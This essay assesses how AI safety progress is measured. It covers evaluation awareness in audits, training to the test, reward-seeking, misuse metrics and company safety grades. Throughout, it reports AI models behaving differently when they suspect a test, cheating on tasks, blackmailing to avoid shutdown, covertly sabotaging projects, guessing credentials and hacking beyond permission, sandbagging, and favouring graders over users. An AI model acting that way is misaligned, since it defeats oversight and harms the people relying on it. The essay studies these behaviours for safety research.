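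Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested in the model's internal states as well as in what it writes. An investigator with tools for reading those states examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts scored 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. It criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

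Several experiments suggest that awareness of being tested usually makes models behave better. In one, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, covert behaviour increased when researchers deleted the passages in which a model reasoned that it was being tested, and decreased when they inserted such passages. Other researchers suppress the internal signals associated with this awareness. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in Opus 4.6, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the signals also raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% in a well-known scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

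The latest result is more worrying, although it comes from a couple of days' work on a single test environment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

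Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Much of this apparent improvement may have come from Fable 5.2 recognising that the temptations were artificial. It still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and overall it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

One response is to make the tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added concrete detail to the scenarios and a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. On Claude models, these changes together cut evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, so evaluation awareness had apparently not distorted the earlier scores much. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic counted awareness only when a model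 stated it. The temptations in the realistic scenarios were also so subtle that some models missed them, which may have made those models look better behaved.

Some signs that a scenario is a test can't be removed. For example, testing whether a model will abuse access to secret files requires giving it that access, which may itself be a sign of a test.

A rough calculation limits how much of the improvement awareness can explain. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of all scenarios. If its real rate of misbehaviour is r, the measured rate is:

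m = r × (1 − a)

Awareness alone could turn a rate of 15% into 2% only if the share of scenarios that models recognise as tests rose from zero to 87%. At Mythos 5.2's share of 43%, a measured 2% would mean a real rate of 3.5%, still far below 15%. The calculation fails if models are better at recognising the scenarios in which they would otherwise be most likely to misbehave, or if researchers miss much of the awareness. Anthropic lists the second possibility among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report. As awareness approaches 100%, a good score stops being evidence of good behaviour. At 95%, for example, a measured 2% could mean a real rate of 40%.

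Recognising a possible test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, though. In 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight.

### Training to the test

Developers can also improve a score by training models on situations that resemble the test. Petri's seed instructions are public, so any company could do this. Anthropic maintains Petri and uses similar methods on its own models. Even a company that keeps test scenarios out of training can adjust the training whenever it gets a poor score. After enough rounds of this, the model will behave better on the test than in real use.

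The blackmail scenario, which Anthropic published in 2025, may be an example. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on it. Lynch and colleagues then tried new scenarios and found sabotage, fraud and false labelling. The progress on blackmail may be real, but models had not learned a general rule against acting behind their employers' backs.

Anthropic replies that, except where marked, the alignment tests for Mythos 5.1 share no tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with the model's training, and that many of the tests cover behaviour the company does not directly train. When a reader raised the same objection to the constitution study, the researcher asked someone on the relevant team at Anthropic, who thought the study's methods differed enough from the company's own to be informative. Outsiders cannot check either assurance without seeing the training data.

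Testing models against another company's rules as well as their own developer's gives some independent evidence. GPT-5.2 violated 2.5% of OpenAI's rules but 15% of Anthropic's, while Sonnet 4.6 violated 2% of Anthropic's rules and 5.6% of OpenAI's. Some of the gap reflects real disagreement between the companies. For example, OpenAI forbids a model to reveal a business's private instructions in a case where Anthropic's constitution favours openness. But models clearly follow the rules they were trained on much more closely than rules they weren't.

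A model can do well on one type of test and badly on another. Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in Anthropic's standard test, but in the constitution study it wrote about 600 lines of working attack code for industrial systems after the auditor spent several turns on a story about training security staff.

### Pleasing the grader

Training rewards a model when a grader approves of its work. The model may learn to do the work well, or only to predict what the grader will approve. An audit cannot easily tell which it has learned, because a model that has learned to get approval will behave well whenever it predicts it will be scored.

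*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested whether models follow their grader or their users and developers when the two conflict. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training chose the rewarded behaviour more often. If the same happens in commercial models, longer training could raise audit scores while making them a less reliable guide to how models behave when unsupervised.

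The experiment left out safety training, which might counteract the effect. Anthropic's data on Mythos 5.1 are also somewhat reassuring. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a grader in most of its long coding tasks, though the prompt did not mention one. The rate did not rise much during training. In exercises meant to teach good values, it was only about 5% by the end. Anthropic thinks that most such reasoning does not lead to cheating. These figures again cover only the reasoning that the model wrote out, and a model can seek approval without writing about it.

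A mistake in the same training run shows how bad behaviour can spread. Some exercises asked the model to use a computer without giving it the login password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then built a new test without this flaw, and every Claude model it tried looked for or guessed credentials in 100% of runs. Mythos 5.1 used more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. An inspection found that around half of the computer-use exercises rewarded hacking or made it possible, and Anthropic has temporarily removed them from future training. It had originally checked these exercises with older models that were not capable enough to find the loopholes.

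Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model, where fair comparisons were possible. Repeating the o3 experiment on each new commercial model would show more directly whether models are learning to do what their users want or what their graders reward.

### Safetywashing

An older objection is that safety tests may just measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of dozens of models a single score based on standard capability tests, then checked how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed that score. Many followed it closely, including results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Better-informed models naturally do this less. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing.

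Behavioural audits are less open to this criticism because they measure behaviour rather than knowledge. Their results also don't simply follow capability. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Opus 5 on most cybersecurity tests but did slightly worse on the audit. Still, some violations are failures of ability. The constitution study also used a different method to look for failures in single answers, and 72% of Sonnet 4.6's 106 confirmed violations there involved made-up facts or figures. One reader asked for these to be counted separately because they reveal little about a model's aims.

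In 2024 the concern was that more capable models would pass safety tests because of their greater factual knowledge. Now they might also pass because they can recognise a test. More capable models are often better at this and at controlling what they reveal. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing a secret side task without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor.

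### Building a credible series

A credible series of test results would need scenarios that developers have not seen. An outside body could keep them secret and replace some each year, because a scenario becomes less useful once developers know about it. Lynch and colleagues call for fixed, shared scenarios that do not favour any developer, but shared scenarios are the easiest to train on. One compromise is to publish old scenarios as new ones replace them.

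Replacing scenarios makes it harder to compare years. Statisticians who compile price indices have the same problem when shopping habits change, and they solve it by measuring both the old and the new basket for one period and linking the two series. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of the old scenarios and model B in 5%. On a new and harder set, B misbehaves in 8% and its successor C in 4%. C has halved B's rate on the same scenarios, so it would score about 2.5% on the old scale. Comparing only the published figures of 5% for B and 4% for C would understate this progress. The method only works if companies keep old models available for testing.

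Researchers also need to keep the auditor, the judge and the model's settings fixed, or rerun older models whenever one of them changes. On OpenAI's rules, GPT-5.2 had a violation rate of 2.5% in its basic version and 7.1% in a version set to low reasoning effort. By changing only this setting, a company could appear to make as much progress as between one generation of models and the next.

Outside testers matter because they catch problems that developers miss. Anthropic acknowledges that outside testers, not its own alignment tests, caught the recent incidents in cybersecurity exercises. In a milder case, a testing partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same, which nobody had noticed. Outside testers' findings would be even more convincing if the developer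 could not choose the testers or veto what they publish.

The results also have to match behaviour in real use. A model that ranks above another in an audit should also misbehave less in randomly sampled sessions of similar work. This cannot be assumed, because Anthropic's audit ranked Mythos 5 ahead of nearly all earlier Claude models, yet Mythos 5 took the unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

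Testers also need to examine the product that people use. Fable 5.1 passes some sensitive requests to older models for safety reasons. Anthropic found that this made the whole system slightly less aligned than the new model alone, because the older models answered some requests that the new one would have refused.

Even a well-run audit can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, an audit of 2,300 similar sessions has about a one in five chance of including it. Auditors improve the odds by choosing situations likely to provoke dangerous behaviour, but they have to think of those situations first. In September, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic acknowledged that its audit still had relatively few scenarios with several agents or very long tasks.

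## Measures of misuse risk

The danger from misuse depends on what a model could help an attacker do, how well safeguards prevent it, and how much harm attackers go on to cause. These quantities can move in different directions. A company may release a model that can answer more questions about viruses than its predecessor but is much better at refusing dangerous requests. In the same year, recorded fraud losses may rise simply because more victims report them.

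### Dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do work that would help an attacker. Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. *Biological weapons development*, TakeOverBench's public tracker of test results, uses this test because the major AI companies share it. Tests of hacking ability set practical tasks and rate their difficulty by the time or experience a human expert would need.

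Scores have risen quickly. People with doctorates score about 38% on a set of open-ended biology questions used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models first beat these experts in 2024 and later outscored them by up to 60%. Models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023, and the best models completed about half two years later.

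In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring improved faster than that trend, as The Decoder reports. In the 2025 report, models still struggled with realistic attacks that took many steps. A few months later, a new version of Claude Mythos passed all of AISI's attack simulations, so AISI will need harder ones to measure further progress.

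Scores on these tests almost never fall. Developers have little reason to make a model worse at biology or programming, because scientists and security engineers need the same skills. AISI's charts also could not show a decline, because they plot the best result so far. A lower score for a new model might not mean that it is less capable, since it might have refused to answer or deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, but it had not caught any doing so unprompted.

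Results also depend on how models are tested. AISI found that allowing models more computing power changes both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. It also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

Capability tests are useful for detecting a new danger but almost useless for detecting that it has passed. If software companies fixed the worst flaws in their products, or suppliers of synthetic DNA screened every order, attackers would get less out of the same model, but its test score would stay the same.

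### A trial with 153 novices

A model that outscores experts on written questions may still be of little help to a novice doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

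The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than how well safeguards worked. Everyone worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

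The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions or finished early | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant. But for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became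 more convinced that it would have helped them.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the sample-size formula used earlier for coding sessions, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group. The upper end of the pooled estimate makes a large effect from those models unlikely, which is more informative than the lack of statistical significance.

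AISI's own studies gave more worrying results. The odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for people with only the internet. AISI also reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use made no clear difference. The findings about written plans and laboratory work are compatible, because having a good plan does not give someone the practical skills to carry it out.

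The models in the trial are now several generations old. Participants did most of their work before GPT-5 became available, two weeks before the trial ended. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Newer specialised systems make fewer of these errors, and users have had more practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, the trial could also overstate the risk because it left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

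Repeating the trial every year with the same tasks would give a much better indicator than another set of questions, but it would be slow. The trial's results came out six months after the last session, and by December 2026 the evidence was more than 15 months old.

### Anthropic's thresholds for biology

Anthropic uses evidence of this kind to decide whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of the company's system cards, describes the lower threshold, CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could give a well-resourced team the extremely specialised expertise the team would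 otherwise need to develop them.

Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. It has since treated Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It thinks no model has crossed CB-2, including Mythos 5.2 in November. But it found this much harder to settle for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

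MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on exercises with human testers. In those exercises, the model had shown poor strategic judgement and had not produced expert-level ideas. Such exercises are slow and expensive to repeat. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR could find dated from May. In a review of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold but doubted that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

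A threshold is a coarse indicator, because a model can become far more useful to attackers without moving from one category to the next. The company that builds the model also writes the definition. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a 2026 change to the wording of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. The old wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, whereas the new wording requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification. A model that greatly sped up such a team's work without replacing its experts might have met the old wording but not the new one, so "below CB-2" may mean something different in November than it did in the spring.

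### How hard safeguards are to defeat

Safeguard strength is a more promising measure of progress because it can increase even as capability rises. Developers can add filters and monitoring, and testers can record how much harder an attack becomes.

AISI's experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards for many harmful requests. In one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. In another, released six months later, the experts needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and had to develop a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

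Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and because AISI does not name them, part of the difference may come from their having different developers rather than from progress over time. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It also found that basic attacks worked on some recent systems and that protection was usually much weaker outside biology.

Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. Robustness seemed to depend mainly on how much work the developer had put into defences. The safetywashing objection therefore applies less to this measure.

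A later test shows that this series is hard to continue. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests to GPT-5.5. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier seven hours, which was for biology. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how well the final version held up.

Hours of expert effort may not remain a good unit either. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, its cost will matter more than the number of human hours. Seven hours of work would deter many people from looking for a jailbreak, but anyone who finds one can share it with others, who then need very little time. Protection against them depends on how fast the developer notices and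 repairs the weakness, which the hours don't measure.

A company could game the figure by blocking the attacks that AISI has reported to it, but this would work less well than training on a fixed set of questions, because human attackers adapt. Sceptics have to take much of the result on trust, because AISI can't publish the details without helping real attackers, and it works with the companies whose safeguards it tests.

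### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models limit how much safeguards can reduce misuse, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. Users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot fix copies it does not control. AISI has seen less progress in protecting these models.

Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

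Strong safeguards on the leading models still give defenders time to fix software, strengthen institutions and prepare for attacks. AISI's report calls this time an "adaptation buffer". The buffer can shrink or grow, so its length would be a useful indicator in its own right. A measure of the best-protected model's safeguards can improve while the buffer shrinks, as seems to have happened between 2025 and 2026. Attackers can choose the weakest model that is good enough for their purpose, so a measure of public danger should track both that model and the strongest one.

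One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026. Filtering removed the targeted abilities without much damage to others, but further training could bring them back. If developers found a way to make the effect last, capability tests on open-weight models could show a danger decreasing, which they don't usually do.

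### Losses reported to the FBI

Actual harm is the hardest of these quantities for a company to dispute. For cybercrime, the best-known American figure comes from complaints to the FBI. Reported losses reached $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26% from the year before, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. About two thirds of the growth in losses therefore came from more complaints, and the rest from a higher average loss.

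More complaints can mean more crime or a greater willingness to report it. CyberScoop points out that the figures rely entirely on what victims submit, and that nobody knows how many victims don't report.

In its report on 2025, the FBI counted complaints that referred to AI separately for the first time. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. This figure could be far too low, because most victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI to write a message or find their name. It could also be too high as an estimate of the harm AI caused, because some of the scams would have succeeded without AI.

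Losses reported to the FBI more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. They then took three years to double again. These totals don't justify concluding that AI slowed fraud or that it caused all the growth since 2022. To estimate AI's share, researchers would need to compare similar crimes committed with and without AI, or obtain the criminals' own records.

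The total also gives little weight to the crimes most relevant to a catastrophe. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the 2025 losses and fraudulent business emails for $3 billion, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Ransomware, which can shut down hospitals and pipelines, accounted for just over $32 million, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). In earlier years the FBI warned that its ransomware figure leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and that some victims report no amount. A wave of attacks on hospitals could therefore barely change the total. The total also lags, since money stolen in January 2025 wasn't included in a published total until April 2026.

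### More than 100,000 software flaws

Security researchers give each publicly recorded software flaw a number, known as a CVE. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to changes in how organisations report flaws.

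Changes in which software flaws are numbered can greatly affect counts of exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck analysis (Garrity, 2026), links much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to a few companies that began numbering flaws in WordPress plugins on a large scale. Many of those flaws might not have received a number before.

Even a real surge in discoveries can raise or lower risk. The flaws were already in the software, and a defender who finds one first can have it repaired. But publication also alerts attackers, and many users install repairs late. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws. In one year researchers publish 100, and users repair 90 before an attacker can strike. The next year researchers publish 300, and users repair 240 in time. The number of known but unrepaired flaws has risen from 10 to 60, so the program is more exposed for now. But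 only 600 hidden flaws remain, so it may be safer in the long run. The count of published flaws does not measure how many of them get repaired.

Both effects have been seen. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software, and the flaw became public in February 2026. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days, and five more groups followed within a week, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Among defenders, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received so many reports that they now handle the less serious ones in public, where more people can help fix them.

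The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a closer measure of harm than the number recorded. VulnCheck puts exploited flaws at about 1.4% of recorded flaws in 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Garrity concludes that warnings about AI-assisted discovery have gone beyond the evidence so far. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. The same share of exploited flaws could therefore mean more damage.

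A steady percentage of a rapidly growing total is not reassuring. The 1.4% compares flaws newly known to be exploited with flaws published in the same period, and the two groups only partly overlap, because attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw. A flood of new discoveries lowers the percentage immediately, even if attackers are as busy as ever. The number of exploited flaws is more informative, and three organisations that count them all found an increase:

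| Organisation | Earlier count | 2026 count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | about 450 (July–December 2025) | 495 (January–June) | +10% |
| Google | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January–August) | +67% per month |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 152 (January–July 2025) | 172 (January–July) | +13% |
| CISA | 72 (1 August–27 November 2025) | 152 (1 August–27 November) | +111% |

The CISA figures, from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), suggest that exploitation accelerated in the second half of the year, after the period Garrity studied. VulnCheck's later numbers suggest the same. Its catalogue held 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. If VulnCheck counted these the same way as the 495 from the first half, the monthly number more than doubled after June while the share stayed near 1.4%.

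Attackers have also become faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn published patches and warnings into working attacks. However, the damage has not clearly grown to match. CISA marked 28 of the flaws it added in 2026 as known to be used in ransomware campaigns, compared with 29 in the same period of 2025.

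The share of serious flaws that users repair before anyone exploits them would be a better measure of whether defenders are winning than any of these counts. It would rise if AI sped up repair more than attack, and fall if AI sped up attack more. No company can improve it simply by finding more flaws.

### From fraud to mass casualties

Figures on everyday misuse, such as fraud losses, provide little evidence about the risk of a mass-casualty attack. Fraudsters can make thousands of attempts and lose almost nothing when one fails, so when AI makes messages cheaper to produce, they quickly make more attempts. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, practical skill and secrecy, and AI helps with only some of these. If banks became much better at stopping suspicious payments, fraud losses could halve without an engineered epidemic becoming any less likely.

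The 2025 complaints that mentioned AI reported losses averaging about $40,000 each. Their combined losses were less than $1 billion, the amount of damage from a single incident that California's law treats as catastrophic.

Figures on everyday misuse show how quickly criminals adopt a new capability and how often they get past safeguards. They are most relevant to cyberattacks, where a ransomware gang and a state trying to shut down a power grid may exploit the same flaw. They are less relevant to biology, where companies' safeguards are stronger. A rise in successful fraud with a particular model would be a reason to retest its biology safeguards, but a fall would not justify relaxing them.

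Deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks would be the most direct measure of the danger, but both optimists and pessimists expect none in most years. Serious but failed attempts would be more informative. AI companies could publish how many users they block for seeking help with biological weapons, what criteria they apply, and how much use they monitor. That count would still miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model.

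## Grades of company safety practices

The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that a model's resistance to attack depends mainly on its developer's effort. If so, outsiders could grade that effort without waiting for an attack to succeed. Such grades could give early warning, because cuts to safety work come before any harm they cause. But graders rely mostly on what companies choose to publish.

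### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known grades appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth edition of an index that began in December 2024. The institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for stricter control of AI, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, trials with human users, outside testing |
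| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, past incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very advanced AI, internal monitoring, research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation |

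The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and benchmark results. They also surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, so one could give most weight to outside testing and another to rewards for finding flaws. Each letter has a value, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

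Existential safety, the domain closest to catastrophic risk, counts for a sixth of the overall score, the same as current harms. A company could improve by a full grade in current harms, fall by a full grade in existential safety, and keep the same overall score.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
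| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

In its key findings, the institute states that no company exceeds C- in existential safety, but the best grade in the full report's domain table is lower, a D+. The experts found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored higher than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

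### Why four editions do not make a trend

The institute published earlier grades in its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Together, the four editions look like a time series:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
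| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Experts on the panel | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The average grade for all companies fell from 1.56 to 1.27 between the last two editions. About two fifths of that fall came from adding Mistral, since the average for the other eight companies fell only to 1.39.

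The panel also changed. Eleven people have served on it, but only four graded every edition. If a newcomer replaces one of five experts grading a domain and gives OpenAI a full grade less than the predecessor would have, the domain average falls by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03. OpenAI's overall score fell by the same amount between December 2025 and July 2026, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C.

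DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half. The company had no published safety framework at any point, so a change in graders or criteria may explain much of this swing. The institute also moved indicators between domains, which makes even the domain grades hard to compare. It counted lobbying under governance in July 2025 but moved policy engagement to information sharing in the next edition.

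Some small facts behind the grades are easier to compare over time than the grades themselves, because they don't depend on who sits on the panel. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, and a year later Anthropic had too. By contrast, the institute credited Anthropic in 2025 with the only trials of biological risk that involved human participants, but in 2026 it found that no company had run such trials on the flagship models it assessed.

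The institute could make grades comparable across editions by asking each new panel to regrade the evidence from the previous edition. Any difference between the old and new grades would then come from the graders, not the companies.

Even a reliable series of grades would have to be read alongside the capabilities of the companies' models. Anthropic's score has barely changed since July 2025, while its models have become far more capable.

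### Scoring the promises

SaferAI, a risk-management research organisation, uses a narrower and more transparent method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a vague one ("we may consider"). The criteria have fixed weights within four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

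No company did well. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The difference was largest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could therefore raise their scores substantially without any scientific breakthrough. Scores for analysing risk are harder to raise, because copying the best existing practices would yield only 39%.

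The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can find the passage and rescore it. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential. SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest of its own, having helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

A high score shows that a framework contains the right kinds of promises, but those promises may still be weak. A company could earn points for setting a clear threshold even if the threshold were too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also break its promises. xAI's framework included a commitment to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

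### Stanford's transparency index

Another index, led from Stanford University, grades companies on openness rather than safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Its indicators include energy use and the sources of training data.

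The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

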